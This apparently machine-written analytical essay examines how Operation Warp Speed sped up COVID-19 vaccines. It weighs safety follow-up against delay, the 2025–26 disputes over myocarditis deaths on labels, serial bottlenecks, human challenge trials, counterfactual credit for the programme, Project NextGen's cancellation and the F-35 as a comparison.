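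Waiting for the usual six months of safety data, instead of two, would have led to more deaths. By the end of March 2021, companies had released enough vaccine for about 100 million people. If half of them were 50 or over, the CDC's estimates for the Johnson & Johnson vaccine imply that leaving those 50 million people unprotected for one month would have meant more than 20,000 deaths. By comparison, nine Americans died from TTS in all the time that vaccine was in use.

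This is a rough calculation. It uses infection levels from the spring of 2021, after the winter wave had passed, and counts only deaths among people who would have had the vaccine. Both choices make the harm from waiting look smaller. However, people who were still waiting might have taken more care to avoid infection, which would make the actual harm smaller than calculated.

A trial that vaccinated 850,000 people would also need 850,000 on placebo. At the infection rates Viele estimated for October 2020, about 100 people a day would fall ill in the placebo group, so the trial could collect Pfizer's planned 164 cases in two days. The company would then know that the vaccine worked, but would have to withhold it from 850,000 people to look for rare harms.

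The argument for delay is stronger for young people. COVID-19 rarely kills them, so fewer of them would die during a delay, and they also face the highest risk of myocarditis from the vaccine. A regulator can authorize a vaccine for older people first and check the surveillance results before extending it to younger people. The FDA did this to some extent, authorizing Pfizer's vaccine for people aged 16 and over in December 2020, for ages 12 to 15 in May 2021 and for ages 5 to 11 that October.

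The May decision came six weeks before the myocarditis warning, too early to get the full benefit of this approach. Prasad alleged that the FDA put off acknowledging the problem until it had extended the authorization. The dates are consistent with his account, but also with the FDA still confirming its first reports. A two-month delay for this age group would have done little harm and let parents decide knowing about the warning.

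### The dispute over labels in late 2026

American labels for the mRNA vaccines have warned of myocarditis since 2021. In June 2025 the FDA made the companies add the myocarditis rates from insurance records and the results of the heart scans. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Pfizer's 2025–26 vaccine lists this addition as the latest change to the warning. The current dispute is whether the labels should also mention deaths.

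On 28 November 2025, Prasad told FDA staff in a memo that the vaccines had killed at least 10 American children. Twelve former FDA commissioners criticised the memo, according to KFF's *FDA Memo Linking COVID Vaccines to Child Deaths May Boost Uncertainty* (2025). A week later the agency's safety reviewers finished a more careful analysis, which Senator Ron Johnson (2026), the Republican chairman of an investigations subcommittee, published the following May.

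The reviewers examined all 96 deaths of Americans under 18 reported to VAERS after COVID-19 vaccination. They judged two deaths "probably" related to the vaccine, five "possibly" related and none certainly related. They rated 62 as unlikely to be related and could not assess the other 27. The seven children whose deaths were rated probably or possibly related were aged 7 to 16 and had all received Pfizer's vaccine, and five of them had myocarditis. On the reviewers' scale, "possible" means that something else could also explain the death, and in several cases a common virus known to cause myocarditis was present in the heart.

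Prasad's figure of 10 matched the reviewers' first count, but they downgraded three cases before finishing their review. He also presented as established what they had called possible or probable. Even so, the reviewers concluded that fatal myocarditis was new safety information for every mRNA vaccine. In a June letter, Johnson (2026) quoted an internal email of 5 December that recommended adding "myocarditis with fatal outcomes" to the labels.

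Studies of patients with myocarditis had found few or no deaths. The physician Jake Scott lists several in *Manufacturing a scandal*, an opinion article for CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. An American study of 333 young patients recorded no deaths from heart problems. A French study followed 558 patients with myocarditis after vaccination. Of these, 0.2% died within 18 months of leaving hospital, compared with 1.3% of those whose myocarditis followed COVID-19.

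These studies are consistent with the reviewers' conclusions. With no deaths among 333 patients, the rule of three rules out only death rates above about 1 in 110. Studies that recruit patients in hospital also miss people who die at home, as at least two of the seven children did. Scott accepts that fatal cases occur but are rare. He supports the label change but rejects Prasad's account of it.

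Nobody can calculate a reliable death rate from the seven cases. Companies had distributed about 138 million doses for American children under 12, but only one of the seven cases was in that age group. Teenagers received the same product as adults, so the distribution figures do not show how many doses went to teenagers.

Johnson also accuses officials more broadly of ignoring warnings in VAERS. In March 2021, Ana Szarfman, an FDA data specialist, told them that their software could hide safety signals. The software flagged illnesses that made up an unusually large share of one vaccine's reports compared with those for other products. COVID-19 vaccines generated so many reports that they could raise the comparison figure and conceal a problem, an effect called masking. Szarfman's alternative method produced about 25 new signals, including sudden cardiac death and Bell's palsy, a weakness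 of the face.

If Johnson's account is right, officials should have investigated those signals. But a signal is only a reason to look further, and masking cannot affect studies that count cases per dose in medical records. Johnson also cites 9,329 reports worldwide of people who died within two days of vaccination, but this raw count is not evidence of harm. About 1% of Americans die each year, so if vaccination had no effect on the risk of death, roughly 27,000 people would die within two days of one of the 488 million doses that Abara and colleagues studied. The true number of coincidental deaths would be lower, because people close to death often go unvaccinated.

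The FDA's leaders have not gone as far as Prasad or their own reviewers. In December 2025 the commissioner, Marty Makary, ruled out a boxed warning, the agency's most prominent kind, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Chief Says No Plans to Put Boxed Warning on Covid Vaccines* (2025). The reviewers had proposed a more modest step, changing the existing warning. *COVID Coverup*, a partisan article in the Highland County Press, reported in October 2026 that the agency had still not acted on their proposal. The product information for Pfizer's vaccine on the WHO's website (2026) already states that "fatal cases have been observed".

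In August 2026 the FDA approved updated vaccines for high-risk groups, according to KSL's *FDA approves updated COVID-19 vaccines*, which leaves many healthy young people outside the approved uses. *Chairman Johnson Releases Internal FDA Memo on COVID-19 Vaccine Deaths* (Raflik, 2026) describes another internal review, which Johnson released in November. The review covered 88 reported deaths among young adults and rated three as possibly related to an mRNA vaccine. All three were women aged 19 to 21 who developed myocarditis after their second dose.

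## Steps that more money cannot shorten

Doctors could find the vaccines' rarest side effects only after millions of people had been vaccinated, and no amount of money could have provided that evidence beforehand. Other steps in developing a vaccine also have a minimum length, which limited how much time Operation Warp Speed could save.

### The critical path

A project's critical path is its longest chain of steps that must be done one after another. The project cannot finish before that chain does. Suppose a company starts a vaccine trial that takes eight months and, at the same time, a factory that takes six. The trial is the critical path, so the company would not get the vaccine any sooner by paying to finish the factory in four months. If it instead cuts the trial by three months, to five, the factory becomes the critical path and the vaccine is ready after six months, only two months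 sooner.

A serial bottleneck is a step that extra money does not shorten, because it must wait for an earlier step or for time to pass. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described how such steps limit computers that split a calculation among many processors. His argument applies to any work with a fixed part, including vaccine trials and AI research. If a fraction f of the work can be spread over k workers, and the rest cannot be spread at all, then

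speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/k).

A project might take one team 40 weeks, including 12 weeks of steps that cannot be shortened. The other 28 weeks of work can be divided among teams, so f = 28/40 = 0.7.

| Teams | Weeks to finish | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 26.0 | 1.54 |
| 4 | 19.0 | 2.11 |
| 10 | 14.8 | 2.70 |
| 100 | 12.3 | 3.26 |
| No limit | 12.0 | 3.33 |

No budget can make this project more than 3.3 times faster. With ten teams, the 12 fixed weeks take up four-fifths of the schedule. Hiring ten more teams would save 1.4 weeks, so a manager would do better to try to cut two weeks from the fixed part.

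Amdahl's formula assumes that the job stays the same size. In 1988 another computer scientist, John Gustafson, pointed out that people often use a bigger computer to solve a bigger problem. In the original 40 weeks, ten teams could do 7.3 times as much work as one. A government can likewise spend money on more evidence instead of an earlier result, for instance by enrolling enough older volunteers to measure a vaccine's efficacy separately in that group.

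### When extra people slow the work

The formula also overestimates the time saved, because it leaves out the effort of coordinating the extra workers. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, argued in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop work to train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. Expanding a group from five people to 20 increases the number of pairs who may need to talk to each other from 10 to 190.

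If each team adds a quarter of a week of coordination to the 40-week project, ten teams finish in 12 + 2.8 + 2.5 = 17.3 weeks. Twenty teams take 18.4 weeks and 40 take 22.7, so adding teams beyond about ten costs more and delays the project.

Warp Speed's planners considered testing several vaccines in one trial with a shared placebo group. With 15,000 people in each group, three separate trials would need 90,000 volunteers, while a combined trial would need only 60,000. The planners still chose separate trials, partly because the companies would be ready at different times and partly because they did not think they could manage such a large trial. They asked the companies to measure similar outcomes so that researchers could compare the results.

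### Which waits were fixed

*A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates* (Berry, Berry and colleagues, 2020) estimates how long each step would take for a two-dose vaccine whose trial began on 1 August 2020. Its traditional trial enrols 30,000 people at 250 a day and then monitors them for six months. The paper compares this with a human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect a small number of volunteers.

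| Step | Traditional trial (days) | Challenge trial (days) | Can money shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the virus and facilities | None | 30–120 | Partly |
| Enrolling volunteers | 120 | 1 | Yes, by opening more clinics |
| Gap between doses | 28 | 28 | No |
| Immune response after the second dose | 28 | 28 | No |
| Watching for infections | 180 | 14 | Yes in a traditional trial, by enrolling more people |
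| Analysis, application and FDA review | 120 | 120 | Partly |
| Total | 476 | 221–311 | |

The immune system sets the length of the two 28-day waits. A company that gave both doses on the same day would be testing a different treatment, and one that counted illnesses too early would include people whose protection had not yet developed. A different product can avoid a wait, however, as Johnson & Johnson's single-dose vaccine avoided the gap between doses. It was 66% effective in Phase 3, well below the mRNA vaccines, though the trials ran in different countries and while different variants were circulating.

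The FDA's two-month rule for safety follow-up was also a fixed wait, however many volunteers a company enrolled.

Pfizer's vaccine was authorized 137 days after the first Phase 3 volunteer joined, faster than under any design that Berry and colleagues modelled. Pfizer left three weeks between doses and began counting illnesses a week after the second, so these two waits took 28 days instead of the 56 in the model. The vaccine also worked far better than the 50% efficacy in the model, and infections were rising. The FDA authorized it 32 days after Pfizer announced its first efficacy result, while the model allows 120 days for analysis and review. This stage was faster partly because Pfizer sought an emergency authorization instead of a full licence.

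### Why more volunteers do not buy longer follow-up

A company can shorten the wait for volunteers to fall ill by enrolling more of them. Suppose that 0.1% of unvaccinated people fall ill each week. A trial with 15,000 people on placebo would record 15 cases a week among them and reach 150 in ten weeks. With 30,000 people on placebo, it would reach 150 in five weeks.

But a trial that ends after five weeks cannot reveal a side effect that begins in the eighth.

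The next table combines the wait for 150 cases with the FDA's two months (about 8.7 weeks) of follow-up. It counts from the second dose and assumes, for simplicity, that everyone receives that dose on the same day.

| People on placebo | Weeks to 150 cases | Weeks to two months of follow-up | Weeks until the company can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 10.0 | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| 30,000 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
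| 60,000 | 2.5 | 8.7 | 8.7 |

Doubling the placebo group to 30,000 brings the efficacy result five weeks sooner but the application only 1.3 weeks sooner, because the application must then wait for safety follow-up. Doubling the group again does not bring the application any sooner.

Faster enrolment could have brought Pfizer's application forward by at most 34 days. Even if every volunteer had joined on 27 July, the trial would not have reached two months of follow-up until 17 October, and Pfizer applied on 20 November.

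A company that wants more volunteers also has to open more clinics, or enrolling them will use up the time the company hoped to save. At 250 people a day, enrolling another 30,000 takes 120 more days.

Companies can also collect cases sooner by running trials where the virus is spreading. Warp Speed's staff used case counts and forecasts for individual counties to help choose sites, but planners could not control the overall rate of infection. Lin and colleagues assumed in their simulations that about 1.5% of unvaccinated people would fall ill in a year, or 0.03% a week. At that rate, 15,000 people on placebo would take about 35 weeks to produce 150 cases. The surge in the autumn of 2020 shortened the trials more than any affordable increase in enrolment could have.

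Enrolling more people cannot show how long protection lasts. A trial of a million people that ended after three months would give no direct evidence about protection in the twelfth month. Lin and colleagues proposed a second analysis after 12 months, with a lower threshold for success because they expected protection to weaken.

### The science finished before 2020

Moderna and NIH could settle the design of their vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genome because researchers had already solved three difficult problems.

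The first was how to keep the spike protein in the right shape. The spike changes shape as the virus enters a cell, and many of the antibodies that block infection recognise the earlier shape. When scientists make the protein on its own, it tends to change too soon. In 2013 researchers held a similar protein in its earlier shape. It came from respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of chest infections in infants. By 2017 they had found that replacing two neighbouring amino acids with proline, a stiffer one, stabilised the spikes of other coronaviruses, including the one that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). In January 2020 scientists compared the new virus's genome with those of its relatives and made the same two changes to its spike.

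Five of Warp Speed's six vaccines used this stabilised spike. AstraZeneca's did not, and it still had 76% efficacy in its American trial, so stabilising the spike was probably helpful but not essential.

Researchers also had to stop the body from reacting against the mRNA itself. Ordinary synthetic mRNA triggers the same defenses in a cell as an invading virus, which causes inflammation and reduces the amount of protein the cell makes. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman, at the University of Pennsylvania, reported that a small chemical change to the mRNA's building blocks largely prevents this. They won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for this work.

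The German company CureVac's vaccine provides a rough test of how much the chemical change matters. Like Pfizer's and Moderna's, it carried instructions for a stabilised spike in particles of fat, but its mRNA lacked the change. In 2021 CureVac reported an efficacy of only 47%. The missing change may not explain the whole difference, because CureVac's dose was 12 µg, compared with 30 µg for Pfizer's and 100 µg for Moderna's, and newer variants were spreading during its trial. But even that small dose caused fairly strong side effects, as one would expect from unmodified mRNA.

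The third problem was delivery, because bare mRNA breaks down quickly and does not easily enter cells. Scientists spent decades developing fat particles that protect it and carry it inside. In 2018 the FDA approved patisiran, which treats a rare nerve disease by using such particles to deliver another kind of RNA.

It took under a year to get from a genome to an authorized vaccine, but much longer to get from the first idea to a product. Researchers showed in 1990, 30 years before the first authorization, that mice make a protein after mRNA is injected into their muscles. More money might have shortened those decades, though much of the work had to be done in series because each result guided the next experiment. By 2020 it was too late to speed up that work. NIH also already had clinical networks from earlier research, including HIV trials, and combined them to recruit volunteers for the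 COVID-19 vaccine trials.

The same programme might have taken far longer if the virus had been harder to vaccinate against. Scientists identified HIV in the early 1980s, and after decades of well-funded research there was still no licensed vaccine against it in 2020.

### The case for human challenge trials

Some scientists wanted to avoid the wait for natural infections altogether. Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith (2020), in *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*, proposed a challenge trial that March, with three stages:

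- Researchers would infect small groups of healthy volunteers with increasing amounts of virus, to find a dose that infected most of them without making them sicker than a natural infection would.
- They would give about 100 new volunteers, aged 20 to 45, either the vaccine or a placebo. After allowing time for an immune response, they would expose everyone to the virus and keep them in isolation.
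- If the vaccine worked, they would give it to at least 3,000 people, including older adults, and compare them with a placebo group to check short-term safety.

Eyal and colleagues estimated that this could save several months compared with a standard Phase 3 trial. They argued that adults can consent to serious risks for the sake of others, as volunteer firefighters and living organ donors do. Many of the volunteers would probably have caught the virus anyway, and in the trial they would have close monitoring and guaranteed care.

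The risk of death was low for this group. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022), a history of the debate, reports that early data from China put it at about 0.03% for young people. If researchers infected 100 people at that risk, there would be a 3% chance of at least one death. British researchers later estimated the risk for a healthy 30-year-old at 1 in 250,000, which lowers the chance of a death among 100 people to 0.04%.

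A challenge trial can also show that a vaccine is harmful before many people have received it. *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies* (Kalimuddin, Waickman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers gave volunteers experimental dengue vaccines and then infected them with a weakened dengue virus. The vaccinated volunteers had worse symptoms than the unvaccinated ones. In an ordinary trial, thousands of people might have received the vaccines before anyone noticed the harm.

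### The objections

Researchers have traditionally run challenge studies only with germs that cause mild illness or that doctors can reliably treat, as *Mixed-methods study assessing the acceptability and feasibility of Human Challenge Studies* explains. Typhoid researchers, for instance, can give infected volunteers antibiotics. In 2020 doctors had no treatment that could reliably stop COVID-19 from becoming severe. They also knew too little about its long-term effects to fully inform volunteers of the risk, which made consent a weaker justification for infecting them.

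Results in healthy young adults might not have applied to the people who most needed a vaccine. *Viewpoint of a WHO Advisory Group* warns that efficacy in healthy young adults does not by itself predict efficacy in older or high-risk people. Researchers could compare antibody levels in the two groups, but in 2020 they did not know what level was protective.

A challenge trial also provides much less safety evidence. If none of 3,000 vaccinated people suffers a particular harm, the rule of three excludes only rates above 1 in 1,000, compared with about 1 in 7,200 for Pfizer's trial. A regulator that accepted the smaller study would save time partly by asking for less evidence. If the regulator still required two months of follow-up in a large trial, the challenge trial would produce an efficacy result sooner but might hardly change the date of authorization.

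In *Human Infection Challenge Studies*, the philosopher Evans (2020) objects that the possibility of a faster vaccine is not enough to justify the risk without some expectation that people will actually get the vaccine sooner. This objection has some force because doses were short in December 2020, and even fewer would have been ready if a vaccine had been authorized in November.

Researchers also disagreed about how long a challenge trial would take to prepare, with estimates from a few months to more than a year. Berry and colleagues calculated that if preparation took 30 days, a challenge trial could save about a month compared with the best alternative, a large trial with interim analyses. That would prevent about 1.1 million infections and 8,000 deaths in the United States. But this assumes the country could give 10 million doses a day, about three times the rate at which companies were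 releasing them in March 2021. If preparation took 120 days, the challenge trial would take 311 days and the large trial between 246 and 306.

### What happened in the United States and Britain

American officials treated challenge trials as a last resort, in case the virus became too rare for an ordinary trial. In August 2020 NIH announced a contract with a laboratory at Colorado State University to make virus for a challenge trial. Johnson & Johnson had a similar worry because its vaccine was months behind the leaders, so it paid for virus production in the Netherlands. Rosenheck recounts that neither effort was ready in time to help. Infections rose, and the ordinary trials finished first.

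The British government committed £33.6 million to a human challenge programme and was the only government to run a challenge study during the emergency. The study began on 6 March 2021, 12 weeks after the FDA had authorized Pfizer's vaccine. It was mainly meant to find a suitable dose of virus and did not test a vaccine.

In *Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge in young adults*, Killingley, Mann and Kalinova (2022) report putting drops containing SARS-CoV-2 into the noses of 36 volunteers aged 18 to 29. They began with three people and planned to give the first ten an antiviral drug if they became infected. After reviewing those cases, the safety committee decided that later volunteers did not need the drug in advance. Everyone stayed in quarantine for at least 14 days, and each volunteer could receive up to £4,565 in compensation.

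Two volunteers turned out to have antibodies already. Of the other 34, 18 became infected, and 16 of those had mild or moderate symptoms. There were no serious adverse events, but 15 people had a partial, total or distorted loss of smell. Kalimuddin and colleagues report that these problems had cleared up or greatly improved within six months. The absence of serious illness is encouraging but weak evidence of safety, because with only 18 infections the true risk could have been as high as 15%.

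In a follow-up study, *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study*, Trender, Hellyer and colleagues (2024) tested the volunteers' memory and reasoning by computer before exposure and for a year afterwards. Relative to their earlier results, the infected group scored slightly lower than the uninfected group throughout that year, though none of the volunteers reported lasting problems with thinking or memory. The groups were small, and infection was not randomly assigned, because everyone received the same dose and only some became infected. But the result supports the critics' concern that researchers in 2020 did not know enough to describe the risks fully.

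The study did produce useful information about the disease. Infected volunteers carried the most virus about five days after exposure, and researchers could grow live virus from the volunteers' noses for about ten days on average. Rapid home tests were good at identifying people carrying live virus.

Researchers could start challenge studies sooner in another pandemic if they did some of the preparation now. *Human infection challenge in the pandemic era and beyond* recommends agreeing in advance on when such a study is justified, who decides, and how to obtain ethical approval and manufacture the virus. But nobody can make doses of a new virus, or find a safe amount to give volunteers, until the virus appears.

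The FDA had relied mainly on a challenge trial to license a cholera vaccine in 2016, but antibiotics can treat cholera. Regulators at the dengue symposium said that challenge studies could not yet replace large trials for dengue vaccines, though they could help companies choose which candidates to develop further. Choosing candidates is also the better use in a pandemic, because a challenge trial of 100 people could identify a weak vaccine before a company enrolled 30,000 volunteers, and the vaccines that passed would still have to meet the usual standard.

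## How much of the speed the programme caused

Operation Warp Speed did not pay for the research that came before 2020, and it could not control how fast the virus spread. Both helped to produce a vaccine by December. Anyone who credits the programme with the speed and wants to copy it is making three claims:

- the vaccines arrived sooner than they would have without it;
- public money was the reason;
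- the same method would work again.

### When a vaccine would have arrived anyway

D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, credit the programme with cutting vaccine development from the usual ten years to ten months. Ten years is a poor baseline because companies would have hurried in a pandemic even without the programme. Pfizer and BioNTech agreed in March 2020 to develop a vaccine together and injected their first volunteer in April, before the administration announced Warp Speed.

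Officials at HHS projected that without the programme a vaccine would have arrived in September 2021, nine months later than it did. In November 2020, White House economists used this projection to value the time saved at $2.4 trillion, according to the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. HHS helped run the programme, so it had an interest in projecting a late date. By mid-November, Pfizer had also announced strong results from a trial the programme had not funded, which made a nine-month delay hard to believe for the first vaccine.

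Ahuja and colleagues assumed that manufacturing at risk gained the United States three months, worth $390 billion. The White House figure is about six times as large because it is based on a delay three times as long and a value per month about twice as high.

Other large figures measure the vaccines' total benefits, including any they would have had without the programme. D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that the vaccines prevented 235,000 American deaths in ten months, a benefit they value at $2.7 trillion. RealClearHealth's *The Truth About Operation Warp Speed* (2025), a favourable commentary, values the reduction in deaths at only $371 billion in the first year, but adds $930 billion of extra economic activity.

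The programme could have caused only a small share of these benefits and still been worth its cost. The highest cost estimate in D'Souza and colleagues' paper is $30 billion, about 1% of the larger estimate of the value of lives saved and 8% of the smaller one.

### Pfizer without federal development money

An opinion article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, treats the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine as a test of what would have happened without the programme. Pfizer took no federal money for development, paid for its own trials and factories, and still finished first.

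The dates mostly support this argument. BioNTech injected the first volunteer in Germany on 23 April 2020. Ninety days later, the US government agreed to buy the vaccine, only five days before the large trial began. *Germany funded the development of Pfizer’s COVID vaccine* (Griffin and Armstrong, 2020) reports that Germany did not agree to give BioNTech its $445 million until September. The large trial was already under way, so the German money can have done little to speed up its first result.

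Slaoui saw the purchase order as more important. In a BioCentury interview, *Slaoui on Warp Speed’s successes, limitations and lessons* (2021), he said that "90%" of the programme's contribution to Pfizer was the financial incentive to take the risk. Nocera and McLean (2023), two journalists who wrote a book about the pandemic, agree that even Pfizer needed a guaranteed market. Companies had reason to worry about demand. GSK rushed to develop an Ebola vaccine in 2014, when Slaoui ran its vaccine division, but the outbreak subsided and governments lost interest.

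Pfizer may have been counting on an order before it signed one, so the order could have affected its work before the contract's date. But governments everywhere wanted a vaccine, and Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, said he had given his scientists "an open checkbook". The order probably had little effect on when the FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine, but it did put Americans near the front of the queue for doses.

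Nobody could have counted on Pfizer's success in advance, so it does not make the rest of the programme unnecessary. If Pfizer's vaccine had failed, the country would have depended on companies that had received federal money. Pfizer also had other kinds of government help, since the FDA let it combine trial phases and its vaccine drew on publicly funded research.

### Moderna's federal support

Moderna had much more government help. BARDA had supported its mRNA technology since 2016, and the company and NIH scientists agreed to start work on a vaccine on 7 January 2020, according to U.S. Medicine's *Operation Warp Speed Counts on Collaborations to Combat COVID-19*. NIH helped design the vaccine and ran the Phase 1 trial, and the government gave the company $955 million for development.

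Moderna took 277 days from its first injection to authorization, while Pfizer and BioNTech took 232. Moderna began human testing 38 days earlier, but both vaccines entered Phase 3 on the same day.

Public money and staff most likely let Moderna, a small company, almost keep pace with Pfizer, a very large one. Pfizer had revenue of nearly $52 billion in 2019 and long experience of running large trials, and its doses were three weeks apart instead of Moderna's four. Because of these differences, the comparison does not show that federal money slowed Moderna down.

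Moderna might have found some of the money elsewhere. It raised more than $1.3 billion by selling shares in May 2020, more than all its federal development awards combined. But BARDA had offered the company up to $483 million a month earlier, which may have encouraged investors. Noubar Afeyan, whose investment firm helped to found Moderna, told Nocera and McLean that it would be very hard to claim the vaccines could have arrived so soon without both the money and Warp Speed's coordination. His company benefited from the programme, but he had little reason to give the government more credit than it deserved.

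Moderna's case is therefore fairly good evidence that public money mattered, but weaker evidence that Warp Speed itself did, because NIH's design work, the Phase 1 trial and BARDA's April award all came before the programme began.

### Management and supply

Money alone did not make every company hurry. In the spring of 2020, after BARDA had agreed to give Johnson & Johnson $456 million, the company's chief executive told Azar that Phase 1 would begin in September. Azar concluded that BARDA had included no incentive to go faster. Johnson & Johnson ultimately began Phase 3 that September. Nocera and McLean's account seems to rest on Azar's side of the conversation, and the company may have sped up for its own reasons, but the account suggests that government pressure sped the company up when the first payment had not.

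Slaoui said the programme was closely involved with the five companies other than Pfizer. The government carried 80% or 100% of their financial risk. Clinics linked to NIH made up 20% to 40% of their trial sites, and officials supplied protective equipment, computer systems and machines for testing samples. The companies discussed every phase of their trials with the programme, which had the final say.

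Some of this help disadvantaged other companies. Carlo de Notaristefani, who ran manufacturing for the programme, needed plastic bags in 12 weeks when the normal wait was 48, so officials made the supplier move his order ahead of others. Slaoui acknowledged that when the government used its priority powers for Moderna and others, "Pfizer would find themselves at the bottom of the queue". The programme may therefore have slowed production of Pfizer's vaccine, which needed the programme's help least.

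Nocera and McLean note that vaccines became widely available in Europe months later than in the United States, and they blame European governments for ordering doses without paying to expand factories. The comparison supports the case for spending on manufacturing, but it overstates how much American spending increased world supply, because American orders also had priority at American factories.

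The programme probably did little to bring forward the first authorization. It did more to ensure that a second vaccine followed a week later and that Americans had enough of both by the spring.

Slaoui was proudest of the speed of development, and he considered manufacturing the hardest part. He was much less satisfied with vaccination. By late January 2021 the states had received 41 million doses and used only about half. "Overall, we're failing, because the objective is to immunize," he told Science (2021). He had assumed that a hospital asking for 900 doses was ready to vaccinate 900 people. He still defended leaving vaccination to the states, but thought the government perhaps should have given them more support. In an interview with Bloomberg (2021), he accepted that the programme had fallen far short of its target for the end of 2020.

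### Rival explanations

High infection rates helped every company, whoever paid for its trial. Efficacy is hard to measure once an outbreak has subsided, as with GSK's Ebola vaccine. The two-month safety rule also limited how early a vaccine could be authorized, so the autumn surge did not determine the date by itself. But with far fewer infections, companies would have waited longer for efficacy results than for the safety data.

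The FDA also changed how it worked, according to D’Souza and colleagues. They report that it moved staff to review trial data as soon as the data arrived, and that it once turned a letter into guidance in two weeks, which usually takes a year. An opinion article from the Independent Institute, which favours lighter regulation, credits much of the speed to dozens of such changes.

These changes help explain how Pfizer moved so fast without federal development money. They cannot be the whole explanation, because Novavax and Sanofi had the same regulator and also had federal money, yet the FDA had authorized neither company's vaccine by the end of 2021. Permission to overlap trial phases is also useful only to a company that can afford to do it. Where a company needed both the FDA's permission and the government's money, having only one would have saved no time, so it makes little sense to divide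 the credit between them by percentage.

The virus was also a fairly easy target. Slaoui explained that the vaccines train the immune system to recognise many parts of the spike, whereas HIV has an exposed loop that can change enormously without harming the virus. He predicted that the coronavirus would struggle to escape the vaccines, which was too optimistic, since later variants weakened their protection. But both mRNA vaccines easily passed their trials against the original virus. The easy target explains why there were effective vaccines to make, but not why factories were ready to make them in December.

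The economist Alex Tabarrok, who had supported the programme from the start, wrote in Marginal Revolution's *What Operation Warp Speed Did, Didn’t and Can’t Do* (2022) that "we got lucky". He thought the investments were wise but could easily have failed.

### Treatments and tests

Warp Speed used the same methods for treatments. Officials backed several drugs at once, promised to buy them and paid for manufacturing before trials had finished, though with less money and looser coordination. By November 2020 four treatments had received emergency authorizations, but that count overstates the programme's success because it includes the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, whose authorization the FDA had revoked in June.

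The programme's first hope was monoclonal antibodies, which are laboratory-made copies of the proteins that fight infection. Patients needed them early, before they were sick enough for hospital, but the companies had developed them so quickly that doctors had to give them through a drip. Overwhelmed hospitals struggled to do that for outpatients. The antibodies then became less effective as the virus changed.

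Much of the research on treatments was also too poor to use. Slaoui counted more than 400 trials, most of which had no control group and so couldn't show whether the drugs worked. NIH ran better trials that tested several drugs against one shared control group, but he said these "took forever" to set up because each hospital's ethics board had to approve them. The vaccine programme avoided this problem by controlling its trials centrally and agreeing on what they would measure.

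In December 2020 the government agreed to pay Merck $356 million to develop a drug for severe COVID-19 and supply up to 100,000 doses. Early Phase 3 results looked good, but the FDA kept to its standard of evidence, as it had for the vaccines, and wanted more than Merck had provided. Merck abandoned the drug in April 2021.

Diagnostic tests fared better after a slow start. A separate NIH programme helped 32 products get emergency authorization and helped supply more than 840 million tests.

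### Project NextGen and the mRNA cancellations

In 2023 the Biden administration launched Project NextGen, a $5 billion successor to Warp Speed, to develop vaccines and treatments that would keep working as the virus changed. BioPharma Dive noted that the project began when urgency had faded and demand for existing products was falling. One of its contracts, worth up to $389 million, was for a nasal vaccine meant to give broader and longer-lasting protection. GHTC (2026), a coalition that promotes global health research, reports that the project appears to have ended in 2025.

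The Trump administration began cancelling NextGen contracts that year. It stopped funding a vaccine from the Atlanta company GeoVax in the middle of a Phase 2 trial, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS abruptly terminates funding for Atlanta biotech’s next-gen vaccine study*. HHS told CBS News that NextGen was wasteful and had spent $1.63 billion on vaccines and $1.19 billion on treatments. Nobody knows whether NextGen would have succeeded, because officials withdrew support before the trials could show whether it had.

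HHS then began cutting its support for mRNA vaccines. In May 2025 it revoked a contract worth nearly $600 million for Moderna to develop a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. On 5 August HHS announced that it was winding down 22 more mRNA projects worth almost $500 million. Some of these were proposals that had not yet won a contract. HHS allowed a few projects that were near completion to continue.

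The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections". Their protection against infection has weakened as the virus has changed, but he leaves out the hospital admissions and deaths they prevented. The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025) reports that the decision to end the contracts followed months of pressure from anti-vaccine activists.

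The cancellations are poor evidence about whether parallel investment works, but they show how much it depends on a committed buyer. A company that has seen the government cancel a contract will probably ask for more money upfront. HHS also said it would favour whole-virus vaccines, which take longer to make than the mRNA vaccines that were ready first in 2020.

### The F-35 fighter

Long before Warp Speed, the Department of Defense had tried manufacturing products while it was still testing them. In 2006, GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* warned that the department planned to produce 424 F-35 fighter jets, for more than $49 billion, by 2013, when it expected to finish the first round of operational testing. This testing checks whether an aircraft can do its job in realistic conditions.

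Testing took about ten years longer than planned, and production continued in the meantime. By 2022, GAO was warning that the department could receive a third of all its F-35s before testing ended (Defense News, *One-third of F-35s could be delivered before operational testing is complete*). Defense One (2022) reported that hundreds of jets would need expensive refits with equipment that would not be ready until at least 2029.

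Early production gave the armed forces aircraft they could fly, but not always sooner. In 2024 new F-35s went straight from the factory into storage because their upgraded hardware and software had not passed testing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By 2025 the cost of acquiring the fleet had risen $89.5 billion above the 2012 estimate, as GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* shows, though refits account for only part of the increase.

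### What separates the successes from the failures

These cases are too few to estimate a success rate from, and lists of government crash programmes tend to include the famous ones. D'Souza and colleagues compiled their list partly by asking a chatbot for important projects. Still, three differences recur.

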